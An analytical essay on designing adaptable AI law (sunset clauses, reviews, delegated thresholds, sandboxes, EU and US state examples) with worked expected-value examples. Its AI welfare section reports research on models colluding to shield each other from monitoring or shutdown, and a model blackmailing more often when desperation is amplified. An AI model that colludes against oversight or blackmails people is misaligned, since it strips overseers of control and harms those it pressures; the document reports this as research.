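### Four ways to arrange a change

Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A scheduled review requires someone to study the rule and report by a set date, but the rule stays in force. With delegated updating, the legislature lets an agency change part of a rule, such as a threshold, without a new statute. A regulatory sandbox lets a few companies test a product under supervision for a limited time, with some rules relaxed.

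| Device | Who makes the change | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature | The rule ends |
| Scheduled review | The legislature, after a report | The rule continues |
| Delegated updating | An agency, within limits in the statute | The old threshold continues |
| Sandbox | The regulator | The exemption ends and the usual rules apply |

The last column matters because passing any law is hard. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes a debate in the first US Congress over whether a law on import duties should expire. Some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block a repeal. But if the law has an expiry date, the president or a single house can block its renewal. A sunset clause on AI licensing therefore favours people who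 oppose licensing, even if both sides accept it as a compromise.

### How temporary laws have fared

Gersen, a legal scholar, thinks temporary laws should be the norm in some areas, especially for newly recognised risks. Legislators know little when a risk first appears, and an expiry date gives them a set time to look again. In the Federalist Papers, Alexander Hamilton similarly defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Congress would have to reconsider the funding every two years, and the opposition would get a regular chance to alert the public. Hamilton's point about the opposition holds even if nobody has learned anything new.

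The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation, which applies a temporary rule to some people or places so that officials can compare them with the rest. An expiry date alone doesn't provide that comparison. If every developer needs a licence for three years and no catastrophe happens, legislators can't tell whether licensing prevented one or the models were harmless anyway.

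Legislatures renew many temporary laws. Congress gave some provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then renewed most of them in March 2006. But a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent.

American states have used sunset reviews mostly for agencies and licensing boards. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) counts 505 reviews in 11 states, of which 104, or 21 percent, ended a board or law. Ohio, which reviews an unusually large number of small boards and ad hoc committees, accounts for 79 of the 104. Without Ohio, the share is about 11 percent. Legislatures often make changes when they renew a board or law. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 cases, they renewed five without significant changes and seven with significant changes or recommendations.

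These counts don't show whether the surviving boards deserved to survive. The evidence on savings is mixed. One estimate found that Texas saved $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews over 27 years, but another study found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. The Mercatus Center, which published Baugus and Bose's study, concludes that sunset review works best as a bargaining tool. A legislature can influence an agency more easily when the agency needs its vote to continue.

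An expiry date also encourages lobbying. Gersen notes that interest groups can seek favours at each renewal, and that legislators can extract favours from them in return. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed a federal backstop for terrorism insurance that was supposed to last three years. Insurers and property owners wanted to keep it, and Congress had renewed it four times by the end of 2019. With AI licensing, by contrast, the best-organised groups would be developers who want it to lapse. They might give legislators useful information about its costs, but they would have little reason to mention its benefits.

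In *Lasting Legislation*, which is mainly about federal taxes and spending, Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams describe two other drawbacks of temporary law in the University of Chicago Law Review: people may have to pay to switch to the new rule and again to switch back, and the law itself may be of lower quality. A developer that expects licensing to end in three years might reasonably hire contractors to handle the paperwork instead of building a permanent safety team.

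Kysar's doubt is easier to answer for AI if the statute provides for gathering the missing information. A three-year licensing law could require developers to report what the licensing process found, and could fund an outside group to analyse it. Otherwise legislators could reach the deadline with only the arguments they had at the start.

### A licensing law that lapses after three years

In the invented example, licensing scores 30 lower than no rule if models are harmless and 80 higher if they are dangerous. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that models are dangerous, the cost and the benefit each build up evenly over ten years, and the law lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it.

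If models are harmless, a lapse saves seven years of costs, or 21. If they are dangerous, a lapse gives up seven years of benefits, or 56. Suppose the legislature rightly lets the law lapse 60 percent of the time in the harmless world, and let w be the chance that it wrongly does so in the dangerous world:

- expected saving from the sunset = 0.7 × 0.6 × 21 = 8.82
- expected loss from the sunset = 0.3 × w × 56 = 16.8w

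The sunset is better than a permanent law if w is below 8.82 ÷ 16.8, or about 0.53.

The sunset is worthwhile only if a lapse is at least 1.14 times as likely when models are harmless as when they are dangerous. A legislature could meet this standard even if it were wrong about half the time in the dangerous world. But a legislature that learned nothing would fail it, because it would be just as likely to let the law lapse in either world. In that case w would be 0.6, and the sunset would do harm.

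The timing of the danger matters more. If all of the benefit comes after year three, a wrongful lapse loses the full 80, and the limit on w drops to about 0.37. A lapse must then be at least 1.63 times as likely in the harmless world. This could well be the more realistic case, since today's models may be safe and later ones dangerous, and it is also the case where legislators learn least from three quiet years.

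A drafter can make a wrongful lapse less damaging by letting only the heavy duties expire. If a disclosure duty remains after licensing lapses, and costs and benefits again build up evenly, a rightful lapse saves 19.6 and a wrongful one loses 35. The limit on w rises to about 0.78.

A scheduled review leads to fewer repeals than a sunset, whether models are harmless or dangerous, because the law continues unless the legislature acts. Suppose a review ends licensing 30 percent of the time if models are harmless and 5 percent of the time if they are dangerous, while a sunset ends it 60 and 30 percent of the time. Compared with a permanent law, the review gains 3.57 and the sunset 3.78, which is a small difference. If all the benefit comes after year three, the review gains 3.21 and the sunset only 1.62. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why a review is safer when the danger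 lies mostly in the future.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists say a choice has option value if keeping it open lets people use information they don't have yet. Option value can justify waiting even when acting now looks worthwhile.

Suppose each year of using a technology brings a benefit of 1 if it is harmless and a loss of 3 if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 20 percent, so the expected value of one year's use is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. After the first year, people may learn whether the technology is harmful, either because time has passed or only if they have used it. The table shows the expected total over two years.

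| Can people stop using it? | How they learn the truth | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | With time | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| No | With time | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Yes | Only through use | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| No | Only through use | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Waiting is better only when adoption is irreversible and the truth emerges with time. In that case, people who adopt now get 0.4, which is better than never adopting, but people who wait get 0.8 because they can avoid the technology if it turns out to be harmful.

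Open-weight releases call for extra caution because nobody can undo them. The effects of a rule can also be hard to reverse, even if the rule is temporary. If strict licensing drives small developers out of business, some won't come back when it lapses.

### Why slow adoption might be best

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which adoption may be irreversible and people learn over time. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some sectors that have switched can't then go back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

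As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best policy is to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up later.

In their worked example, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. At 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years.

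Society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, for two reasons. Its potential damage also grows faster, and most of its benefits lie further in the future, so society loses relatively little by delaying it for a few years. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should instead adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

The same numbers weaken the case for short sunsets. Three years without a disaster lower the chance of an eventual one only from 20 percent to about 18 percent, while 20 years lower it to about 8 percent. If AI risk resembled this example, a legislature reviewing a licensing law after three quiet years would have little reason to change its mind.

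Companies adopt too fast in this model if they don't bear all the damage they cause. A tax designed for each sector would correct this, but the government would need detailed information to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a sandbox in which low-damage sectors adopt freely and the others wait until a set date. They prove that if companies ignore part of the damage, some policy of this kind is always better than leaving them alone. Regulators would still need to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous.

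The advice depends heavily on the assumption that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, regulators discover harm only if people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If adoption is reversible, even a somewhat pessimistic regulator should allow it quickly, see whether it causes harm, and stop it if necessary. In the invented example, ignoring the value of learning, a year's use has a negative expected value once the chance of harm exceeds 25 percent. Including that value makes the year's use worthwhile up to 40 percent.

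If adoption is irreversible, partial adoption is often best in Gans's model. If the chance of discovering harm equals the share of possible uses adopted, the best plan in the last row of the table is to allow two-thirds of uses in the first year. This gives an expected total of about 0.47, slightly better than adopting everywhere and much better than waiting.

Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Researchers can find some dangers in a laboratory, but the Hugging Face breach came to light only after it had happened. Delay is most useful for dangers that researchers can study without deploying a system widely, and for systems that nobody can withdraw once they are released. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions cautiously and note that faster adoption could be best if regulators can prevent misuse.

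### Hard limits when the developer knows more

In these models, the public learns at the same time as everyone else, but in practice developers usually learn about their systems first. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines what a regulator should do without knowing what the developer will find out, or how quickly.

In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. A developer advances it, learns privately along the way, and decides when to stop. Each advance is permanent because people can't unlearn how to build something. The regulator can tax development but can't make the tax depend on whether the technology later proves harmful. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn.

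A fixed fee combined with a hard quota (a level of development that nobody may exceed) achieves this. Suppose that at each stage the developer gains 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful, while society gains 1 or loses 3. The developer will continue if it is more than 50 percent confident that the technology is beneficial, but society would want it to continue only if that confidence were above 75 percent. The developer pays nothing extra for going further until it reaches the quota. If bad news persuades it to stop before then, the more cautious regulator would also want it to stop, and so has no reason to interfere.

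The quota guards against a developer that is 60 percent confident, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Without a quota, the worst case is that no bad news arrives and its absence keeps the developer just confident enough to continue, so society's losses can grow without limit. The absence of disasters also reassures people in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but in Koh and Sanguanmoo's it reassures the party that is already too willing to take risks.

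The drawback of this guarantee is that the quota also stops a developer with excellent reasons to be 95 percent confident, because the regulator can't distinguish good reasons from weak ones. If the technology is in fact beneficial, society loses the good it would have done beyond the quota.

The result also depends on demanding assumptions. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the danger, although real developers and regulators often disagree from the start. The developer always wants at least as much development as the regulator. The regulator can observe the level of development and enforce the quota, which would be hard if a company trained models in secret or abroad. The regulator prepares for the worst about what the developer might learn, but it still needs a probability that the technology is harmful to set the quota.

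Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policy to regulatory sandboxes, which regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted for financial technology by 2020. The resemblance is loose, because a sandbox relaxes the usual rules for some companies while they test a product, whereas the quota binds everyone. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, but developers can keep building without joining one. Ranchordás has also warned that regulators learn little from badly designed sandboxes. If only confident companies apply, for example, the results are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

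If the regulator also learns, the best quota rises when the regulator becomes more optimistic about safety and falls when it becomes less so. The quota should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change. An agency that raised a threshold because developers complained, without learning anything about the danger, would lose the protection the quota provides.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the model so that people learn both from using the technology and from the passage of time. The best policy is now a speed limit, which caps how far the technology can advance in each period and changes with the evidence. Among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through, at least when the technology can take only a finite number of levels. That matters for legislation because a developer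 that expects the regulator to abandon a limit may plan accordingly.

Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI improvement has a similar purpose, though the theorem doesn't show that any particular limit is right. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set a limit, who should set it and how to enforce it. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, they judged that the 2023 call to pause training of the largest models had been premature, because more powerful systems hadn't done significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal.

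### Letting an agency update the rule

If a legal limit is meant to change with the evidence, someone has to update it, and a legislature that meets for a few months a year is poorly suited to doing so. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, argue that lawmakers often leave a law unchanged for five or ten years, while expert knowledge about AI can become outdated within months. They want binding minimum standards that officials revise as they learn more.

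Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 calculations when technological progress makes that necessary, although Reuel and Undheim criticise the threshold as having no provision for updating it. California's frontier law gives officials less power, since a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

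The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Either can also revoke the power, or veto a particular change within three months. The legislature therefore keeps control, but the power doesn't lapse if the legislature is too busy to vote.

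Reuel and Undheim concede that adaptive governance can bring regulatory capture, uncertainty for companies and weak oversight. Capture is a particular worry for AI because much of the expertise is in the companies being regulated. A statute can limit capture by requiring the agency to publish the evidence for each change and by letting the agency change a threshold only within a stated range.

An agency with broad powers may also keep using a statute that no longer fits the problem. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make such powers expire unless Congress reauthorises them, which would give Congress a reason to revisit old laws. But the same partisan gridlock that lets statutes become outdated could also cause a safety agency's powers to lapse by accident.

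### Europe changes its timetable

The EU's AI Act also requires the Commission to review every year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

Political pressure led to a major change long before that evaluation. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that in May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay.

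Kolt and colleagues had expected the Act to be difficult to amend, but an amendment went from proposal to agreement in only about six months. Delaying the duties had a practical justification, because companies can't easily comply with standards that don't exist. But the delay wasn't based on evidence about how well the duties protect people, since they hadn't started. Because of the delay, the scheduled evaluation will have less experience to examine.

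### Colorado replaces its law and Utah extends one

In 1976 Colorado became the first state to use a sunset provision, according to Baugus and Bose, but its 2024 AI Act had no expiry date. The Act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's main duties as risk management programmes, yearly impact assessments, disclosures to consumers and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

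The Act never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and in April xAI sued to stop it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April while the case continued. Senators introduced a replacement four days later. The legislature finished passing it on 12 May, after final votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

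The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties, which start in January 2027. Developers must document a system's intended uses and known limitations. Companies that use the system must tell people they are using it, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and let people correct false data and ask for human review. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

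The expiry date in the new law applies to its leniency towards companies. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. From 2030, the attorney general can sue straight away. This is a sensible use of a sunset, because companies need the most help while a law is new, and their duties continue even if the legislature forgets about the date.

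Utah, by contrast, set its 2024 AI law to expire in May 2025, a year after it took effect. The law required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and stopped companies from escaping consumer protection law by blaming an AI system. It also created a state AI office and a sandbox in which a company could get reduced fines or time to fix violations while it tested a product. In 2025 legislators extended the law to July 2027 and separately narrowed the disclosure duties.

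Colorado replaced its open-ended law before it took effect, while Utah kept its temporary one. Two states are weak evidence, but the number of people who wanted to change each law seems to have mattered more than its formal duration. Legislators are likely to revisit a law that burdens a well-organised industry whether or not it has an expiry date. Utah's legislators also had a better way to learn. The state's AI office studied the use of AI in mental health care, and in 2025 the legislature passed specific rules for mental health chatbots. Colorado's legislators heard many predictions about their first law but replaced it before they could observe its effects.

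### Which approach suits which dispute

Evidence could gradually settle how dangerous frontier models are, so rules for these models are the best candidates for updating. Disclosure and incident reporting requirements should be permanent, with an agency free to adjust the thresholds, because letting them expire would leave the legislature with less information for its next decision. Licensing is burdensome enough to need a scheduled review, and a sunset is reasonable if the benefits of licensing start early and disclosure rules still apply after it expires.

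A sunset clause in a law on AI training and copyright works better if tied to the final court judgment than to a fixed date. A three-year levy on training passed in 2026 would lapse in 2029 even if the Supreme Court were about to decide whether training infringes copyright. If the Court decided in 2027, the levy would continue for another two years. The clause also needs a review date in case the parties settle before judgment, as they did in *Bartz*.

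Protections for AI systems that might suffer should be permanent, because better evidence may never come and temporary protections would lapse whenever supporters lost a majority. Expiry makes more sense for a declaration that AI systems are nonsentient, because a future legislature would have to defend the claim in public to renew it.

Hamilton's argument about the opposition is the best reason for an expiry date when the dispute is moral, such as how much future generations should count. Regular votes let people who have changed their minds change the law, but also leave future generations dependent on decisions in which they have no say.

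## What hedging costs

A rule that works under several answers is rarely the best rule for any one of them. The hedging premium is how much worse a hedged rule does than the rule one would have chosen knowing the answer. In the invented example, the trigger rule does 5 worse than having no rule if models are harmless, and 15 worse than licensing if they are dangerous. At a 30 percent chance of danger, its expected premium is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.

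If models are harmless, developers and their customers bear most of the loss of 5, through paperwork and delay, while if models are dangerous, the people they harm bear the loss of 15. A legislator who talks mostly to developers will therefore hear mainly about the smaller loss.

### What it would be worth to know first

The premium of 8 is also the most that learning the answer before the vote could be worth to the legislature. A legislature that knew the answer would get 0 if models were harmless and −20 if they were dangerous, for an expected value of −6. The trigger rule's expected value is −14, which is 8 lower.

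The trigger rule's premium equals the value of learning the answer only while the trigger rule is the best choice for someone who doesn't know it. At a 5 percent chance of danger, the premium would be 5.5, but the best choice would be no rule, which has an expected regret of 4. The legislature could save 1.5 by dropping the trigger rule, so learning the answer would be worth only 4.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, which sharply lowers their value. Suppose a study reaches the right conclusion 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. An alarming result raises the estimated chance of danger from 30 to about 63 percent, where licensing is barely better than the trigger rule. A reassuring result lowers it to about 10 percent, where the trigger rule is still best. The study is therefore worth only 0.1, compared with 5.75 if it were 95 percent accurate.

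Without the trigger rule, the less accurate study would be worth about 8.1, because its result would decide between disclosure and licensing. A good hedge thus makes research less valuable, and legislators who have passed one may stop paying for research. That would be a mistake with this hedge, because the trigger depends on a reliable measurement.

Caution about the evidence also slows learning. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies someone who doesn't know how informative the data are and wants to minimise their largest possible regret. They treat a large body of evidence as weaker than it is, in case it is nearly worthless. If the data are even slightly informative, they eventually learn the truth, but more slowly than someone who knew the data's quality.

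### What compliance costs firms

Official estimates of compliance costs leave out some of the losses from hedging. They include what firms spend, but not the products they delay or the harm that a weak rule fails to prevent. Many of the published figures concern the EU's AI Act.

In its original impact assessment, the European Commission put the highest total cost for providers of high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. The Commission assumed that technical standards would be ready. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that costs would be 34 percent higher without those standards, adding €68 million to €204 million a year.

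The 34 percent comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early. A fifth of them expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, about 13 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and about 27 percent expected a rise of 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. Counting them as expecting no increase gives an average of 34 percent, and leaving them out gives about 57 percent. Both averages rest on companies' guesses about duties that hadn't started.

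Estimates for individual firms and systems vary even more. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission first put the maximum burden for companies at €10,000 and later said several costs could be higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and overhead of up to 17 percent of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent to a 2021 study, published three years before the Act became law. The paper also describes the figure as a share of a system's total expense, which would add about 20 percent to the other costs.

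In August 2026, as the amendments postponing the high-risk duties entered into force, the industry group ACT | The App Association pointed out that delay doesn't make compliance cheaper. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) put the cost at hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product.

For general-purpose models the share is much smaller. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the heaviest duties then under discussion would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 calculations. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules and the app developers for lighter ones, but both could be right about the cost, because €400,000 is 40 percent of a €1 million budget and 0.4 percent of a €100 million one. Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most unless the law exempts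 them, as California's Senate Bill 53 does from its heaviest duties.

Some of this spending may buy little protection. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that high costs encourage firms to get around the Act, while fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue encourage them to obey its letter. A firm could respond to both by paying lawyers to keep its product out of the high-risk category.

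### Cheap duties in large numbers

The AI Act also required companies to make sure their staff understood AI well enough. Commission staff put the extra cost at no more than about €1,000 per company on average. But about 222,750 companies with ten or more employees use AI, so the total could reach €222.75 million a year, which is more than the highest estimate of the added cost of missing standards. The Commission staff also concluded that the duty didn't achieve its purpose.

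At the same time, the Commission proposed dropping companies' duty to register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. That would save at most 1,485 companies about €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. The EU's data protection authorities opposed both changes, according to Niestadt. Their case for keeping registration is much the stronger of the two, since even a slight improvement in public oversight could be worth €148,500.

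In the invented example, fifteen duties that each cost 2 in the harmless world would together cost as much as licensing. Their benefits probably wouldn't add up the same way, because several duties might reveal the same danger. A legislature considering a sixteenth duty should therefore ask how much it would add to the fifteen already in force, which can be much less than it would achieve alone.

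### Rules weak enough for everyone

When a rule needs everyone's agreement, the least worried person decides how strong it can be. In September 2026, a Republican US senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down AI systems that looked dangerous. A single objection from another Republican stopped the attempt, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that week that such a switch wouldn't work in the long run, so it isn't clear how much protection the objection prevented.

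Suppose the most sceptical members of the invented legislature will accept a loss of at most 2 if models are harmless. Disclosure passes, and society still loses 70 if models are dangerous. Passing it may also make legislators less willing to do more, since they can say they have dealt with AI.

At a 30 percent chance of danger, the expected value is −30 with no rule, −22.4 with disclosure and −14 with the trigger rule. If passing disclosure meant the trigger rule could never pass, supporters of the trigger rule should hold out for it only if it had more than a 47.5 percent chance of passing later. That threshold would be higher if waiting itself did harm. If passing disclosure didn't change the trigger rule's chances, its supporters would have no reason to hold out.

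There is little evidence on which is more realistic. California's legislators planned further bills after Senate Bill 53, so passing a modest law doesn't always end legislators' interest in passing more, though the Hugging Face breach may have renewed it in this case.

### Hedges as signals

People may treat a precaution as a statement of belief. If a law requires companies to look after their chatbots' welfare, some users will conclude that chatbots have feelings, and those who are lonely may find it harder to leave a companion app. A levy on AI training could likewise persuade people that training is theft, or that authors have been paid and have no remaining grounds for complaint.

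A law can state that paying a levy isn't an admission of infringement, and courts will probably respect that, but most of the public won't read the clause. Choosing measures that have another good justification does more to avoid implying a position on the disputed question. For example, a company can keep old models for research without saying whether they suffer.

Hedging may also affect the models that read it. In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk*, one commenter objects to Anthropic telling Claude that its moral status is an open question. The commenter thinks a well-aligned system would care only about people, so telling Claude this implies that it might be selfish and could make it so. Others reply that if people value the welfare of AI systems, a system that shares their values would too. Nobody in the exchange offers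 an experiment, but developers could run one by training otherwise identical models with and without the message.

### AI welfare against AI safety

Sometimes a hedge against one danger interferes with a hedge against another. The most discussed case is the tension between AI safety and AI welfare, where the same actions that protect people from a dangerous system could wrong a sentient one. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examined this tension in 2025, and MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of the field, calls it structural.

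| Safety measure | What it is for | Possible harm to a sentient system | A milder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that deceive the model | Show how it acts when it thinks the stakes are real | Distress | The mildest test that gives a clear result |
| Monitoring | Catches misconduct | Loss of privacy | Limits on who may read the records |
| Retraining | Corrects dangerous behaviour | Changes to its goals or character | A stored copy of the earlier version |
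| Shutdown | Stops harm in progress | The end of its existence | A pause that it can resume from |

Pausing an AI system, the milder version of shutdown, has had the closest legal study. Yoshua Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman, Max Tegmark and Yuval Harari have all worried that AI rights would obstruct an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law could allow one even if a future AI system were a natural person, meaning someone whose basic rights the state recognises but didn't create. A corporation raises no such problem because the state can dissolve it. A pause that preserves the system's weights and current state resembles quarantine or detention before trial, which the law permits with safeguards. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

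Suspending an AI system is a good hedge when people don't know whether it is dangerous or sentient. If it is dangerous, it stops. If it is sentient, it can continue later, and if it is neither, the owner loses some service and pays for storage. But someone could steal a dangerous model from storage, so the owner would have to guard it for as long as it exists. Alexander and Simon also suggest that a system with rights might be more willing to accept suspension than one that people can delete at will. This prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, and Alexander and Simon don't think today's language models qualify for such rights.

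Requiring a hearing before each suspension could undo the benefit by causing delay. If the delay lowered the trigger rule's value in the dangerous world by 10, to −45, the rule would fall below the floor of −40. Officials should therefore be able to suspend a system first and hold the hearing afterwards.

Other conflicts are harder to resolve. The philosopher Adrià Moret argues in *AI Welfare Risks* that restricting an AI system's behaviour and training it with rewards might each harm it. Developers rely on these methods to make models safe, so a law that banned them to protect AI systems could expose people to much greater danger. Eleos AI's *Research priorities for AI welfare* accepts that controlling AI systems may be justified or even necessary, and warns that naive attempts to cooperate with them could be dangerous.

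Concern for AI welfare could also spread to the models that developers use to check other models. Some safety schemes rely on these checks, which fail if the two models cooperate. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a model that cares about another model's welfare may have a motive to protect it from monitoring or shutdown. Researchers haven't shown that this leads to collusion in current models. The paper also notes that too little cooperation between models can cause accidents.

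Long argues in *Understand, align, cooperate* that we need not choose between safety and welfare, because many of the best measures serve both, though he accepts that some tensions are real. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) offer some experimental support in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. They study states that resemble good or bad welfare and affect behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, it showed more signs of frustration and broke more rules. Further training reduced both. In an earlier experiment they cite, artificially strengthening a model's internal representation of desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test from 22 to 72 percent.

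The results are preliminary, and artificially induced states have much stronger effects than those that arise in ordinary use. The proposed remedies also bring back some of the conflict. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend testing models after a history of failure, which would cause suffering if the states are real. Training a model to show less frustration could make it safer and perhaps happier, but it could also remove the outward signs that something is wrong.

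Even research meant to protect AI systems has this problem. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), researchers studied a model's preferences by exposing it to criticism. They considered dropping the unpleasant conditions in case these did harm, but went ahead because the findings might protect many future systems. Mild criticism had no detectable effect, while extreme language could make the model stop taking part, so they ran pilot tests to find a level in between. A legislature that required welfare research could also require similar pilot tests, and little would be lost if models feel nothing.

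Starting with measures that serve both human safety and AI welfare might be politically easier. According to a comment in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, people are unlikely to grant AI systems costly protections unless people benefit too. Where no measure serves both goals, the statute has to specify which comes first. A workable clause would let developers use any safety measure they need but require them to record which milder versions they considered. If no system is sentient, developers lose the few hours of work spent on that record.

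### Disclosure against security and lawsuits

Disclosure can also make a model more dangerous. Attackers can learn from a published safety plan which threats a developer tests for, and a detailed incident report may show them how to repeat the incident. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring that the full report go to officials and that a shorter version be published once the developer has fixed the flaw. Outsiders then can't check the omitted parts, as happened with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

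The conflict with lawsuits is harder to resolve. Injured people can use a developer's own reports against it, which gives the developer a reason to write vaguely. US law deals with a similar problem in transport by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from use in damages suits. An equivalent rule for AI would encourage candour, but it would also weaken both Hanson's liability scheme, which depends on proving what went wrong, and Casper and colleagues' proposal to let courts compare developers' records.

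One compromise is to keep a developer's report out of court but let injured people obtain the underlying logs and test results. Developers would then have less to fear from an honest explanation, and victims could still prove their case. This compromise works only if the law also requires developers to keep the logs.

### The case for committing to one answer

Hedged rules are often harder to follow than simple ones. For example, the Commission's first plan for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties tied their start to when standards would be ready. KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) objected that companies couldn't plan around such a trigger. Another industry group asked for fixed dates, but an association of small businesses preferred to tie the start to the standards. This may be because small companies, unlike those with compliance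 departments, care more about having instructions than about knowing the date.

A firm rule can also deter better than a hedged one. Under licensing, a developer knows it needs approval, but under the trigger rule it may build a risky model and hope it scores just below the threshold. A copyright law that plainly required permission would discourage copying before it happens, while a levy lets any developer copy if it pays.

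Voters can hold legislators to account more easily for a clear bet than for a hedge. A legislator who votes against all AI rules because models are harmless will look wrong after a disaster, but supporters of a hedge can say they were prepared for anything. Publishing the expected result under each answer before the vote would make that excuse harder. If the trigger rule then lost 50 in the dangerous world instead of the expected 35, voters could see that it had failed.

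Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue for commitment on AI personhood. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious and, even if they were, wouldn't have the single, lasting self that personhood requires. They fear that almost any right granted to AI would lead to more, until people lost control, and they point to a proposal in Delaware for a company run entirely by an AI agent. They want the law to keep people in charge of AI systems and to require registration.

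Both requirements make sense whether or not AI is conscious, so a hedged law could include them. The slippery slope argument is less convincing, since Idaho and Utah protect animals without making them persons. But chatbots, unlike animals, can argue for more rights, so protections for AI may be more likely to lead to personhood. Hoel and Aguirre also recommend designing systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If that worked, it would remove the uncertainty, but it depends on knowing which designs can't be conscious, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

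### When a bet is better than a hedge

Strong evidence is the most obvious reason to bet. In the invented example, the expected-value thresholds require a legislature to be about 94 percent sure that models are harmless before it bets on having no rule, but only 62.5 percent sure that they are dangerous before it bets on licensing. The second bet needs less evidence because a mistake does less damage.

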